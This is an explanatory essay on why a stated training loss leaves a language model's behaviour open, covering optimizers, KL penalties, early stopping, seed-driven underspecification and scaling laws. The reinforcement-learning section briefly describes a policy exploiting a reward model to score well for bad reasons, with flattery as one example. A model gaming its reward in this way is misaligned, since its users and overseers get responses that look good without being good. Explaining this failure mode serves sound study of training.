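# Why a stated training loss does not determine the trained model

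## Loss functions, training steps and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. To set them, a training program measures how badly the model does on some data, changes the weights slightly to improve the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The program measures performance with a loss function, which computes a number from the model's outputs that is lower when the model does better. The stated objective is the developers' published description of a training stage, usually its loss or the reward it maximizes. Two teams can start from the same stated objective and end up with models that behave differently, because the result also depends on settings that aren't in the formula.

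OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's training and safety tests, states a typical objective: "OpenAI reasoning models are trained to reason through reinforcement learning." In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A second team trying to train the model from the quoted sentence alone would not know what scores the responses or which model to start from. It would also have to choose how far the weights move at each step, how many steps to take, whether to hold the model close to its starting point and how tightly, and which saved copy to release. Settings like these, which are chosen by people rather than learned during training, are called hyperparameters.

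### One step, and then many

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate. Its effect can be seen in a toy model with a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3. At w = 0 the loss is 9 and the gradient is −6. Training from there on this same loss function gives different results for different values of η. With η = 0.1, one step moves w to 0.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. With η = 1, the first step moves w to 6, where the loss is again 9, and the next step moves it back to 0, so w alternates between 0 and 6 indefinitely. With η = 1.1, the loss grows at every step.

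The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent applies the formula above, with the same η for every weight. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Many developers use AdamW, which also shrinks every weight a little at each step as part of the update, not through a term in the loss.

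The learning rate usually changes during a run. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of an open model with 16 billion weights. In the first stage, the learning rate rose over 2,000 steps to 4 × 10⁻⁴, stayed there for most of the run and then fell towards 4 × 10⁻⁵.

Using all the data to compute the gradient at every step would take far too much processing, so each step uses a batch, which is a sample of the data. An epoch is one full pass over the data. The amount of training in an epoch depends on the sizes of the dataset and the batch. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on maths and open-ended prompts, used batches of 1,024 prompts and trained for fifteen epochs on pools of different sizes. A pool of about 5,000 prompts gave four batches per epoch, with the remainder dropped, for a total of 60 iterations.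 Pools of roughly 3,000 and 1,000 prompts gave totals of 30 and 15. The number of epochs alone would therefore leave the amount of training uncertain by a factor of four.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls checkpoints "snapshots", and its evaluations are of the final ones unless it specifies otherwise. The checkpoint that developers continue with need not be the end of any run. Partway through training Instella-MoE, the team ran three versions of one stage on slightly different data and averaged the three sets of weights equally. No gradient step had produced the averaged weights, but the team continued with them because they scored 80.9 across twelve benchmarks, against 79.7 for the best of the three versions.

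### Predicting text

Training a modern assistant takes several stages, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. The first and longest is pre-training, and the later stages are called post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers training on instructions, then the reward model, then the methods that optimize against human preferences. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that base-model training of their open 32-billion-weight model took about 47 days and post-training about nine. They ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other settings, and then had to choose which run to keep.

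In pre-training the model reads a very large body of text and predicts each token, a word or a fragment of one, from the tokens before it. The loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = average over positions t of −log p(token t | all tokens before t)

The logarithm is natural, so a position adds nothing to the loss if the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. By the end of pre-training, after 7.1 trillion tokens, the Instella-MoE loss had fallen to roughly 1.7, which means a typical probability of about 18% for the right token (e⁻¹·⁷ ≈ 0.18).

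"Predict the next token" is a correct but incomplete description of even this simplest training objective. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues added a second loss for predicting one token further ahead, with a weight of 0.3 that they later cut to 0.1. They added a third, with a weight of 10⁻⁴, to spread the work evenly over the model's "experts", sub-networks of which only a few handle any given token.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The data are now prompts paired with good responses, and the loss is the same cross-entropy over a smaller set of positions:

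loss = average over response tokens of −log π(token | prompt, earlier response tokens)

π is the policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Averaging over only the response is a choice. For example, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) masks out the prompt tokens, so the loss does not measure how well the model predicts the question, and trains for three epochs.

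### Scoring responses

It is often easier for a person to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from a public dataset. To a question about who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder that political positions change, and the second answer was the preferred one. A reward model is a model that learns from many such comparisons to give any response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Developers often build one by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its last layer with one that puts out a single number. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, its loss is

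loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer y_w. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Because the loss depends only on the difference, adding 100 to every score does not change it, and a reward of 7 has no meaning without other scores to compare it with.

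### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In this stage, the policy generates responses and the reward model scores them. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the gradient as the cross-entropy gradient from earlier stages, with each generated response weighted by its reward. A response with a high reward therefore acts like a fine-tuning example with a larger weight.

The trouble is that a reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy that chases its scores hard enough will find responses that score well for bad reasons. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is typically the model at the end of supervised fine-tuning. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write it in what is now the standard form:

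maximize the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses to them. (Maximizing this is the same as minimizing a loss equal to its negative.) The number β is the KL coefficient, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over responses y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

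Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

KL = 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The divergence is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm; with base-2 logarithms, the same divergence would be 0.531 bits. A policy identical to the reference has a divergence of 0 nats. If the reference is split evenly between two answers, a policy that always answers A has a divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the maximum for that reference. The order of the two distributions also matters. Swapping them, so that the reference is 0.9/0.1 and the policy is 0.5/0.5, gives a divergence of 0.511 nats. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and the divergence adds up along them, so an average shift of only 0.01 nats per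 token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

The penalty per nat depends on β, which developers set very differently. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used a coefficient of 0.01, with the final fine-tuning checkpoint as the reference. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used 0.001, and *Where and What to Reward?* used no KL penalty. The shift from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1 would thus reduce the reward by 0.0037 units in the first case, 0.00037 in the second and nothing in the third, yet "trained through reinforcement learning" describes all of these runs equally well. The coefficients are not strictly comparable, because β has a meaning only relative to the size of the rewards.

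The penalized objective has an exact solution that depends on β and π_ref. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this solution to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks nobody has to model human taste. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known result, run a piece of code against tests, or count whether a response kept to a word limit. The objective is then

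maximize the average of r(x, y), where r(x, y) = 1 if y passes the check and 0 if it fails

with or without the KL term. The reward need not be all or nothing. For one type of question in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* the model predicted a number p, and the reward was 1 − (p − y)², with y here standing for the correct value. A prediction of 0.8 where the truth was 1 would earn 0.96, and a prediction of 0.2 would earn 0.36. A checker makes the scoring more exact, but it settles none of the other choices. One comparison in *Where and What to Reward?* sets an answer checker against a reward model on maths, and to isolate the effect of the reward, the two runs had to share the same problems in the same order and all their other settings.

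The settings also change a great deal from stage to stage within one model. These are some of the values that Liu, Ranjan and colleagues published:

| Stage of Instella-MoE | What training optimizes | Peak learning rate | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | next token, plus the two extra losses | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | cross-entropy on example conversations | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 epochs |
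| DPO | preference pairs, with β = 5.0 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.75 of an epoch |
| Reinforcement learning | checkable instructions | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,400 steps |

The learning rate in the DPO stage was 5,000 times smaller than in pre-training, and the stage ended a quarter of an epoch early. On the first attempt DPO converged, but an overlooked setting made the resulting model do worse on benchmarks than the fine-tuned model it had started from. The team suspected the mechanism that balances work among the experts, which they had tuned for the much higher learning rates of the earlier stages. They compared two runs that differed only in whether this mechanism was on. The model sent 54% of tokens to a different first-choice expert than before DPO when it was on, and 5% when it was off. They switched it off, and DPO then improved the responses without damaging the model's reasoning.

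## Four ways a stated loss leaves the outcome open

The setting that spoiled Instella-MoE's first DPO run does not appear in the DPO formula. Such cases are instances of a general argument, which runs as follows:

1. A training run starts from particular weights, applies an update rule a limited number of times and returns one particular set of weights.
2. A loss function ranks sets of weights by how well they do on the training data. It contains no starting point, update rule or stopping time.
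3. The ranking settles which weights the run returns only if every symbol in the formula has a value, exactly one set of weights has the lowest loss, the updates head there, and the run lasts long enough to arrive.
4. In the training of large language models, at least one of these conditions usually fails.
5. Some of the weights that a run could return instead produce different behavior, in ways that matter to the people who use the model.

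The stated loss therefore does not determine how the trained model behaves. The first three premises are close to definitions. The argument could fail at the last one, because a loss that leaves the weights open would still determine behavior if all the weights that training could reach produced the same behavior.

The conditions in the third premise can fail separately, and the failures are easy to confuse. The simplest is a formula with unspecified settings. "Maximize reward with a KL penalty" describes a family of objectives until someone specifies β and π_ref. A fuller statement of the loss fixes this problem, so it gives no reason to doubt that a complete loss would determine the model. The reasons for doubt come from the other failures, which remain after every symbol has a value.

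One of the four ways is that training usually ends before the loss gets as low as it could, because the budget runs out or the developers are satisfied.

A stated loss also leaves the outcome open when it has no single minimizer, meaning no one setting of the weights that makes the loss as low as possible. Many settings may reach the same lowest loss. There may also be no finite minimizer, as with the reward-model loss when the model can rank every training pair correctly. For one pair, the loss is 0.007 at a score difference of 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and a larger difference always lowers it further. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, describe the same situation in simple classifiers, where the loss on perfectly separable data approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

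Finally, the program may update the weights using something other than the gradient of the stated loss. AdamW does this by design when it shrinks the weights, and code that estimates a KL penalty from samples can do it by accident.

### One loss and two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show all of this. For an input (x1, x2) it predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2. The training data are a single example, the input (1, 2) with the correct answer 5, so the loss is

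loss = (w1 + 2·w2 − 5)²

This formula is complete, but the loss is zero at every point on the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−1, 3). For the new input (1, 0), the prediction is w1. The line has a point for every value of w1, so zero loss is compatible with any prediction for that input.

The gradient is 2·(w1 + 2·w2 − 5) × (1, 2), so gradient descent always moves w2 twice as far as w1. From (0, 0) it moves along (t, 2t) and reaches zero loss at (1, 2). A sign-based optimizer uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount. From (0, 0) it moves along (s, s) and, with small enough steps, ends at (5/3, 5/3). Adam would head for the same point because it rescales the gradients, which cancels the factor of two. Gradient descent from (3, 0) moves along (3 + t, 2t) and ends at (3.4, 0.8).

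These three runs all fit the training example perfectly, but they predict 1, 1.67 and 3.4 for the new input. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, in general, gradient descent on linear models with losses of this kind ends at the zero-loss point nearest to its start. One of their examples uses almost the same data, the input (1, 2) with the answer 1. In that example, a different optimizer ends at different points on the line depending on its step size.

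Stopping before the loss reaches its minimum also changes the trained model. With η = 0.01, each gradient step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so ten steps leave 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of it. A run from (0, 0) therefore ends at (0.65, 1.30), 65% of the way to the minimum. With η = 0.02, the same ten steps would cover 89%.

The code may not match the written formula. Suppose, again with η = 0.01, that the program also shrinks both weights by 2% at every step. The run converges to (0.83, 1.67), where the shrinking exactly offsets the gradient update. The written loss there is 0.69 instead of zero, and more steps would not reduce it.

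| Training run | Final weights | Loss | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Sign-based steps from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 0 | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 0 | 3.4 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0), ten steps | (0.65, 1.30) | 3.04 | 0.65 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0), weights shrunk 2% per step | (0.83, 1.67) | 0.69 | 0.83 |

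Adding a penalty on the squared weights, λ·(w1² + w2²), can remove the tie. With λ = 0.01, the loss has a single lowest point at (0.998, 1.996), and any run that reaches the minimum ends there, whatever its starting point or optimizer. The statement of the loss has to include the value of λ, since λ = 1 would move the minimum to (0.83, 1.67). Even with a single minimum, the result can still depend on the starting point and the number of steps if the run is too short. From (3, 0) with η = 0.01, gradient descent reaches the old zero-loss line within a few dozen steps, then moves slowly along it because the penalty is small. After 1,000 steps w1 is still 2.96, and after 10,000 it is 1.32.

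### The effective objective

The run that shrank its weights by 2% per step ended exactly where the penalized loss with λ = 1 is lowest, so that loss predicts the run's result better than the stated loss does. This penalized loss is the run's effective objective, meaning the formula, with all settings filled in, that best describes what a training run favored in practice.

The three runs that reached zero loss also have effective objectives, because each selects among the zero-loss points by its own criterion. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at the point on the line with the smallest sum of squared weights, and from (3, 0) it ends at the point closest to (3, 0). The sign-based run ends at the point whose larger weight is as small as possible. The optimizer therefore partly determines a result that people normally credit to the loss. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should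 Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers of neural networks should choose optimizers for their effect on the solution, and not only for speed.

For larger networks, an exact formula may not exist. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) proves that even for a single ReLU neuron, a unit that outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise, no explicit function of the weights captures which solution gradient descent reaches. In some cases, a formula does capture this to within a constant factor. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) similarly shows that when a deep linear model is trained to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, gradient descent does not tend toward the smallest solution under any of the standard measures of size. An effective objective is therefore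 best treated as an approximate description that is useful for comparing runs.

### Underspecification

With one training example and two weights, some freedom is inevitable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether large datasets remove this freedom in full-sized systems for images, medical records and text. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data.

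In their test, they train the same model several times and change only the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices, such as the starting weights. They check that the copies score about the same on ordinary test data, then give them stress tests, which are inputs chosen to probe some property that the ordinary test does not measure. If the copies' results differ on these inputs, the pipeline did not determine that property.

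Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were trained with different random seeds. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images gave little or no indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The wider spread supports the argument here. The 56-point drop in the average does not, because it happened to all fifty copies and so the seed cannot explain it.

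A second experiment is closer to today's assistants. The team pre-trained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. All hundred models did about equally well, with scores that correlated with human judgments at 0.87 to 0.90. For many professions, the team then measured whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. More accurate models were not much more likely to rely on gender associations, so the task did not require them.

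Underspecification is a different problem from a loss that sets the wrong target. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a model with the lowest possible loss would have to use it. Better optimization would make that fault worse, and the remedy is a different loss or different data. The same is true of a reward model that overrates flattery. Retraining helps distinguish the two problems because a wrong target tends to produce the same defect in every run, while an underspecified property varies between runs. A model can have both problems.

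The effect persists in newer models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognizer built on a language model with two billion weights. They used six seeds and started every run from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on the first set had the highest on Common Voice.

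After three epochs of training instead of one, the gaps between demographic groups varied at least as much across seeds. A bigger and more varied dataset reduced this variation on most measures but did not eliminate it. These were short fine-tuning runs, and nobody showed that any of them had reached a minimum. Such seed experiments show that a complete loss and a fixed dataset leave behavior open, but they do not show how much of the difference comes from stopping before a minimum and how much from ties in the loss.

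### Language models with nearly equal loss

There is a mathematical reason to expect such freedom in language models. Cross-entropy averages over the training text, so a model's behavior in a rare situation barely affects it. Suppose that one kind of question makes up a millionth of all positions in the text, and that the right next token has a probability of 0.9 there and a single alternative 0.1. If a model instead gives the right token 0.01 and the alternative 0.99, its loss at those positions rises by an average of 3.8 nats. Its loss over the whole text rises by only 0.0000038, too little to notice next to a loss of 1.7. If the question never occurs in the text, the model's answer to it has no effect on the loss.

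Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this non-identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data do not single out one model. They distinguish several forms. Two models may agree on everything in the training text but differ on prompts that never occur in it. They may differ slightly in loss but greatly in some ability. Or they may compute exactly the same function with different weights, so that they behave identically until they are fine-tuned, when they can diverge.

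For the middle case, the paper proves a result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from worked examples in the prompt. The proof takes an idealized model of text that has this ability and makes its answers wrong only on prompts that consist of n worked examples and a question. Such prompts become exponentially rarer in the text as n grows, so the KL divergence between the original and altered models falls below any threshold. Low loss alone therefore cannot guarantee the ability, and something else in training must explain why real models have it.

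The paper's experiment uses a toy language whose only sentences are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A small transformer trained on these sentences never sees a prompt such as "abaa", which no continuation could turn into a valid sentence. The model might still continue the prompt until it has equal numbers of a's and b's, but the training loss does not measure whether it does. Models given ordinary training did so for 43.7% of such prompts on average. The team then trained two more groups with an extra loss term that discouraged equal counts on these prompts in one group and encouraged them in the other. The first group produced equal counts for 0% of the prompts and the second for 83%. Validation losses on normal sentences were 0.0215 for ordinary training, 0.0223 for the first group and 0.0199 for the second.

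Because of the extra terms, the contrast between 0% and 83% shows only that such models exist, not that ordinary training would find them. The same experiment provides better evidence on that point, because the rate ranged from 34% to 63% across twenty seeds of ordinary training with no extra term.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They used artificial text from a known grammar, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained one transformer normally and another of the same design with an added objective meant to make it less useful for later tasks. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to recover parts of the grammar. Its accuracy was 89.9% with the first model and 83.1% with the second on one task, and 49.2% and 42.3% on a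 harder one. This contrast also depends on sabotage, but the normally trained models kept improving on such tasks after their loss had stopped falling. The team could run these tests only because the datasets were simple. They thought that training on real text until the loss reached its minimum would take too much computation. In real models, the effects of stopping above the minimum are therefore probably mixed with those of ties between different models with the same loss.

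Some evidence suggests that scale reduces the problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between models that differed only in their seed. After an early period of agreement, the models diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Models also agreed more on common tokens than on rare ones. These results are reassuring for ordinary text but less so for unusual prompts, because an average over tokens is as insensitive to rare situations as the loss itself.

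### If the code fixes everything, is the point trivial?

A skeptic could accept all of this but reply that it matters little, because no one expects the loss formula alone to determine the model. The full training program also includes the optimizer, the starting weights, the seed and the stopping rule, and the program as a whole does fix the outcome.

The objection that the whole program and the data determine the outcome is nearly right as a statement about computers. But if the outcome follows only from both together, a reader who has only the loss cannot work it out. The objection would matter if people always published the program, or if they never drew conclusions about a model's behavior from its objective alone.

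Even when a program fully determines the trained model, a tiny change to the starting weights can lead to a substantially different one. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes an experiment that held every source of randomness constant and changed one first-layer weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The trained model was substantially different from the original. The program determines the model much as the exact motion of a thrown die determines the number it lands on. In practice, even identical code may not produce the same model, because processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Ginjala and colleagues list this as one influence they did not control.

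Readers therefore need developers to report more than the loss, but not the full program. Some settings push the result in a predictable direction, as the penalty λ does in the two-weight example, so their values are informative. A seed's value has no predictable effect, so readers learn nothing from knowing that it was 1234. It is more useful to know how much the results vary between seeds. One measure of unequal error rates between ethnic groups is the gap between the worst- and best-served groups divided by the overall error rate. Ginjala and colleagues calculate that, on this measure, two systems trained once each on their smaller dataset must differ by more than 0.30 before the difference exceeds what a change of seed could produce.

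## Stopping before the minimum: early stopping, epochs and checkpoint choice

Language models usually stop training above the minimum of their loss, and a formula from 2022 gives a rough idea of how far above it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a model named Chinchilla, along with a formula for final loss based on more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

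N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E estimates the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the cost of using a network of finite size. The third is the cost of taking finitely many steps on a finite sample of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

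L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token

(Losses per token are comparable only for the same text and the same way of cutting it into tokens, so Instella-MoE's loss of 1.7 does not mean that it reached this floor.)

Chinchilla therefore stopped about 0.25 nats above the floor. Of that gap, 0.083 comes from the network's size and would remain however long it trained, so the minimum for a network of this size is near 1.77. The other 0.163 comes from too little data and too few steps combined. The formula cannot separate the two because, when a model reads each text only once, every extra step also brings new data. Better optimization on the same data could have lowered the loss by at most 0.163. Halving that amount through longer training would take about twelve times as many tokens.

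The program that fitted the constants itself stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure and repeated the fit. It found that the original paper had rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which noticeably biases the predictions. It also found that the program had minimized the average error over the runs instead of the sum. Both have the same minimizer, but the average is hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before it had converged. The resulting constants imply training on about 70 tokens per weight. The corrected fit implies about 20, which is the ratio that the Chinchilla team used and that their two other methods support.

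| Constants | Floor | Finite size | Finite data and steps | Predicted loss for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| 2024 refit | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

In the refit, the size of the network accounts for about half of the gap, compared with a third in the original. The floor is uncertain in any case, because it describes an infinitely large network with infinite data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice on how to divide computation between size and data. But the formula predicted loss poorly when *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) extrapolated it to runs with 50 times more computation.

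Even the smallest estimate of the shortfall, 0.075 nats, is far larger than the loss from getting a rare question wrong. In the earlier example, the question made up a millionth of the text, and nearly always getting it wrong added 0.0000038 nats to the model's loss. The shortfall is about 20,000 times as large.

### Early stopping as a hidden penalty

Early stopping means ending a run before the training loss reaches its minimum. The decision to stop is usually based on a separate signal, such as the validation loss (the loss on data held out from training). For a linear model with squared error, we can derive the effect of early stopping on the result with simple algebra.

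The loss of such a model is shaped like a bowl. With axes along the bowl's own directions, it splits into separate terms, one for each direction:

½ · s · (w − w\*)²

Here w is the model's position along the direction, w\* is the position of the minimum, and s is the curvature, which says how steeply the loss rises on either side. A pattern that shows up strongly in the data has a large s, and a faint one has a small s. The gradient is s · (w − w\*), so each step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs. A run that starts from w = 0 and takes t steps ends at

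w = w\* × [1 − (1 − ηs)^t]

Suppose instead that the run goes all the way to the minimum, but that the loss includes a penalty of ½ · λ · w². The total slope, s · (w − w\*) + λw, is zero at

w = w\* × s / (s + λ)

In both cases the model learns only a fraction of each pattern, and a smaller fraction of the faint ones. When s is small, the first fraction is close to ηts and the second to s/λ. These agree if λ = 1/(ηt). For η = 0.1 the fractions are:

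| Steps | Matching λ | Strong pattern (s = 1): stopped / penalized | Faint pattern (s = 0.01): stopped / penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 65% / 50% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99.997% / 91% | 9.5% / 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 100% / 99% | 63% / 50% |

After 100 steps, the model has learned the strong pattern almost completely and less than a tenth of the faint one. Almost all of what it learns in the next 900 steps is the faint pattern. A developer who stops at step 100 has chosen, perhaps unintentionally, a model that largely ignores faint patterns.

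The two columns differ because the matching penalty is only approximate. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the exact one. They prove that each step of gradient descent lands on the minimizer of the same loss plus a penalty whose weight in a direction of curvature s is

s / [(1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1]

With η = 0.1 and t = 100, this weight is 0.095 for the faint pattern and 0.00003 for the strong one. So for this simple model, the effective objective of a stopped run has an exact formula that, unlike the stated loss, includes η and t.

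Their main theorem compares how accurately the two methods recover the true weights from noisy data. It assumes infinitely small steps, replaces ηt with a continuous training time, and sets λ to one over that time. The expected squared error of the stopped run is then at most 1.69 times that of the penalized one, for any inputs and any stopping time. If each method uses its best setting and the errors are averaged over many possible true weights, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22.

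Later papers differ on which method is better. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, prove that the error from early stopping is never more than a constant factor larger than the error from a comparable penalty, and that on some problems it is far smaller than even the best penalty achieves. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) shows that the best penalty can come close to the accuracy limit in a setting where the best stopping time cannot. Both results can hold, because early stopping can be somewhat worse and still be within a constant factor. In either case, the stopping time affects what the model learns as well as how much compute training takes.

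For other losses the match is looser. Wu and colleagues cite a result for all smooth convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. Under that result, the weights from stopping early and from penalizing differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends the link between stopping early and penalizing to a family of penalties that includes the KL divergence. If a run starts from pretrained weights instead of zero, the same algebra gives a penalty on the distance from those weights, so stopping a fine-tuning run early keeps the model near the one it started from.

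Losses of real networks are not convex, and no such guarantee covers them. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits using either ordinary gradient descent on small batches or a quasi-Newton method, which also estimates curvature. Without early stopping, the quasi-Newton method reached much lower training losses, but its solutions did worse on new images. When the researchers stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two optimizers did about equally well. The quasi-Newton solutions still lay farther apart, with higher barriers of loss between them, so the networks still differed even though early stopping had made their test losses similar.

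### Epochs and repeated data

A common rule is to stop training when the validation loss starts to rise, which suggests that the model has begun to memorize its training data. OpenAI departed from this rule with InstructGPT, one of the first instruction-following assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the supervised model's validation loss rose after one epoch, but the team trained it for 16. The extra epochs improved both its reward-model scores and its human ratings. The team chose the final supervised model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts. The stated objective of this stage was to imitate example responses, but human preferences also influenced which model was chosen, before any reinforcement learning.

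A model's accuracy can hold steady or improve while its loss rises, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 at one held-out position and 0.3 at another, where it ranks a wrong token higher. Its average loss is 0.86. After more epochs, its predictions are more confident, and it gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02. The average loss has risen to 1.98, but the model's top choice is still right at the first position and wrong at the second.

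The same conflict appears in recent work on agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), 10 of 11 fine-tuning runs had their lowest validation loss after the first epoch, but the checkpoint that solved the most tasks always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have reduced the share of tasks solved by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the same questions were used to pick the best checkpoint and to measure its advantage.

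Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested much heavier repetition. They fine-tuned models on worked solutions with long written reasoning and gave every run the same 51,200 updates, each on one example. Some runs used 51,200 examples once each, while others repeated a few hundred examples many times. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on two years of a maths competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

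| Epochs × examples | Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Within each column, the loss function, number of updates and peak learning rate are the same. Repeating the training examples more than doubled accuracy, even though the researchers had tuned the learning rate on the single-epoch run, which should have favored that run. Validation loss rose throughout. Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where the model could predict nearly every token of its training examples, and the researchers suggest using this as the signal to stop. Training the smallest model past that point hurt its performance.

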